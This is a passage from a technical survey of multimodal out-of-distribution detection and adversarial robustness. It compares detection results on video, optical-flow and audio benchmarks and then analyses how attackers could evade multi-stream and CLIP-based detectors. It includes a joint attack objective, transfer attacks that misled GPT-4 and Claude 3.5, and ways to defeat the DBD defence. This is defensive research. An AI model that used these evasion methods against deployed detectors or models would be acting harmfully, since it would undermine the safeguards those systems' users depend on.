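On HMDB51, the predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.998. The detector turns both into probabilities and measures the distance between them. If the formula predicts 90% "run" and 10% "kick" but the joint classifier outputs 50% for each, the distance is 0.57, and the clip is suspicious even if video and flow agree. On near-OOD Kinetics clips, using this distance as the score gave an FPR95 9.9 points lower than using the disagreement between video and flow.

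The full detector adds two older signals: the distance of the features from the region that ID clips occupy, and the joint logits. It combines the logits with the rest as ViM does. These two signals account for most of the detector's performance. On far-OOD clips from HAC, features and logits alone had an FPR95 of 41.7%, and adding the new score lowered it to 41.6%. On near-OOD clips, the new score lowered it from 64.8% to 64.0%.

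### Comparing the methods

In *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) replaced NP-Mix with Feature Mixing, a faster way to make outliers. Feature Mixing randomly selects some of a clip's video features and some of its optical-flow features and swaps them. They then trained the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes when given the mixed features. Feature Mixing made 2,048 outliers in 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.55 seconds for NP-Mix.

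Published averages for these methods aren't directly comparable, because the papers used different scores and networks. The table shows far-OOD results with HMDB51 as the ID data, using video and optical flow. DPU is a later refinement of A2D.

| Training | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Energy | 29.7% | 92.6% |
| A2D with NP-Mix | Energy | 22.7% | 93.9% |
| A2D with Feature Mixing | Energy | 20.0% | 94.2% |
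| A2D with NP-Mix | ViM | 11.8% | 96.8% |
| DPU | Best existing score | 11.1% | 97.0% |
| DPU | Modality-aware | 10.1% | 97.0% |

In fair comparisons, Feature Mixing had an FPR95 2.7 points lower than NP-Mix with the same score, and the modality-aware detector had one 1.0 point lower than the best existing score on the same networks. Comparing Feature Mixing's 20.0% with the modality-aware detector's 10.1% would be a mistake, because most of that difference may come from the energy score. Switching from energy to ViM, a score designed for single images, lowered FPR95 by 10.9 points without any change in training.

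The modality-aware detector did better on Kinetics-600, with an average far-OOD FPR95 of 39.7% against 45.9% for the best existing score on the same networks. Feature Mixing did not always help either. With EPIC-Kitchens as the OOD data, it raised FPR95 from 8.1% under standard training to 10.2%.

### What sound adds

Sound can help or harm detection, depending on the score. The table compares near-OOD AUROCs from Dong and colleagues for networks with standard training:

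| ID data | Score | Video and flow | With audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Energy | 68.3% | 72.4% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Nearest neighbours | 63.6% | 60.6% |
| Kinetics-600 | Energy | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| Kinetics-600 | Nearest neighbours | 74.6% | 66.0% |

The joint classifier can learn to ignore sounds unrelated to the action, such as music or a passing car. The energy score depends only on the classifier's output, so these sounds may have little effect on it. A nearest-neighbour distance uses every feature, so irrelevant sounds obscure useful differences, much as uninformative directions do in the Mahalanobis distance.

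Doorenbos and colleagues measured each stream's contribution with EPIC-Kitchens as the ID data and Kinetics as far-OOD data. Their detector had an FPR95 of 15.4% with video alone, 28.9% with flow alone and 48.5% with audio alone. Video and flow together gave 12.8%, and adding audio lowered this to 10.8%, even though audio performed poorly by itself. On near-OOD data with the same three streams, however, their detector had an AUROC of 65.5%, against 73.3% for the best score based on a network's outputs.

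A second sensor doesn't guarantee good detection. Liu and colleagues simulated a car with a camera and a laser scanner, placed unfamiliar objects on the road, and scored each point the scanner measured. Simply joining the two sensors' features gave an FPR95 of 98.8%. Training with Feature Mixing reduced it to 25.9%.

### Do more streams make evasion harder?

A common argument for using several modalities is that an attacker would have to fool the detector for each one. Suppose one detector checks a clip's images and another checks its sound, each misses 10% of outliers, and the system rejects the clip if either detector does. If the detectors' errors are independent, the system misses 1% of outliers.

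This can fail even without an attacker. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two detectors' errors and $p$ the share that each misses, both miss

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

If each detector misses a fraction $p = 0.1$ of OOD clips and their errors have correlation $\rho = 0.5$, both miss 5.5% of the clips. Correlated errors are likely when both streams record the same event, since a new action that looks like a known one may sound like it too. Rejecting a clip when either detector rejects it also increases the number of ID clips rejected. If each detector rejects 5% of ID clips independently, the system rejects 9.8% of them.

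Whether the argument holds against an attacker depends on which streams the attacker controls. Someone who can only play sounds near a camera can't change the picture detector's score, so that detector still catches 90% of outliers unless the attacker can also choose an outlier that it misses. Causing false alarms is easier, because altering one stream is enough to get an ordinary clip rejected.

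This protection depends on keeping the scores separate. Suppose the system instead adds a video score and an audio score and accepts any clip with a total of at least 10. Ordinary clips score 6 in each stream, and outliers score 2. An attacker who raises an outlier's audio score to 9 gets it accepted with a total of 11, although its video score is still 2. A joint classifier that reads all the features can have the same weakness, so adding a stream may give the attacker another input to exploit.

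An attacker who controls both streams is in a far better position than the 1% figure implies. When a classifier and its detector read the same image, one change to the pixels has to work against both. With separate detectors for pictures and sound, changing the pixels doesn't affect the audio score, so the attacker can work on evading each detector separately. If an attack gets 95% of outliers past each detector and the failures are independent, about 90% get past both.

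A check on whether the streams match makes the task harder by tying the two problems together. But it is one more score that the attacker can include in the search:

$$\max_{\delta_v,\,\delta_a}\; s_v(x_v+\delta_v) + s_a(x_a+\delta_a) + \lambda\, s_{va}(x_v+\delta_v,\; x_a+\delta_a)$$

Here $\delta_v$ and $\delta_a$ are the changes to the video and the audio, $s_{va}$ is the matching score, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

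Most MultiOOD tests use two streams, video and optical flow. Software computes the optical flow from the video frames, so anyone who controls the frames controls both streams. The main experiments with A2D, Feature Mixing and the modality-aware detector used unaltered clips. They show that extra streams help detect natural outliers, but they do not measure how much those streams would hinder an attacker.

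### Attacks on the shared space

CLIP's weights are public, so someone attacking a CLIP-based detector already has most of it. Only the class names, the negative labels and the threshold may be secret, and the class names are usually easy to guess. MCM also has a usable gradient, so the attacker can alter a picture of a mailbox to move its vector towards that of "a photo of a stop sign" and get it accepted.

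Attacks on CLIP as a classifier suggest that altering an outlier image would get it past MCM. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed images from ten datasets by at most 4/255 per pixel value, and the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 67.9% to 0.0%. These attacks started from images of known classes and aimed only at a wrong label, so they don't measure how often an altered outlier would pass MCM.

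Image changes computed on CLIP also fool other models. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) searched for a single pattern that moves pictures towards a chosen concept when added to them. They used CLIP, public images and the names of the target model's classes, but not the target model or its training data. They compared the direction in which the pattern moved a picture's CLIP vector with the direction from the text vector for the original concept to the one for the chosen concept. They also randomly rescaled, rotated and shifted the pictures so that the pattern would not depend on features specific to one model. The pattern produced the chosen label on up to 85% of images for ImageNet classifiers and over 99% for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

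The attack also misled GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, multimodal language models since replaced by newer ones, with success rates of up to 80%. Such models have no fixed list of classes, so it is less clear what an OOD detector for them should reject. The success rates measure whether the attack changed the concept the model recognised, not whether a detector would have flagged the picture. They show that an attacker may be able to change what a commercial model recognises without access to the model, or even any queries.

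### Two CLIP-based defences from 2026

Krakover and colleagues use CLIP to detect images altered to fool a separate classifier. Their detector compares each image with ten sentences, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the similarities into one score, using weights derived from 200 clean images. CLIP can be sensitive to such changes and still classify noisy images well, because an image's vector can shift slightly but measurably without moving closer to another class name. The wording of the sentences also matters, as "A noisy image" was useless but "An image with noise" separated clean from altered images for most attacks.

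The average AUROC over seven attacks was between 92% and 94% for three of the four classifiers and 85.0% for the fourth. The attacker was oblivious, since all seven attacks targeted only the classifiers and not CLIP. Even so, two of the attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, lowered AUROC to between 63% and 86%. Krakover and colleagues explain that the changes these two attacks make follow the edges in the image and look less like noise. It may also matter that both attacks search for the smallest change that works instead of using a fixed budget. An adaptive attacker could aim for either property, or add the detector's score to the objective, since the score is a weighted sum of similarities and easy to differentiate.

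The other defence, DBD, tries to correct CLIP's label rather than reject the image. It makes 31 copies of the image by cropping, compressing, blurring and similar operations, and keeps the 16 on which CLIP is most certain. The copies' vectors scatter around the original's if the image is clean, but tend to shift in one direction, back towards the correct class, if an attacker has altered it. When the directions agree closely enough, DBD moves the image's vector in that direction, 2.5 times as far as the copies moved on average.

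With DBD, CLIP ViT-B/16 labelled 93.8% of the attacked images correctly but only 67.8% of the clean ones. A real defence should not make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the attack's use of the true labels. The attack pushed each image away from its true class, even when CLIP would have mislabelled the clean image, so reversing the push revealed the true class. When the attack used CLIP's own predictions instead, accuracy on six datasets was 66.8% on attacked images with DBD, compared with 67.5% on clean images without it. That is still a very good result against an attacker who doesn't know about DBD.

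The stated threat model assumes this attacker, who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the defence. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because companies can keep their defences private, but Sehwag and colleagues warned against relying on such secrecy. An attacker who knew about DBD could average the gradient over the same cropping and blurring operations, or look for a change that moves the copies towards a second wrong class, so that the repair produces the error.
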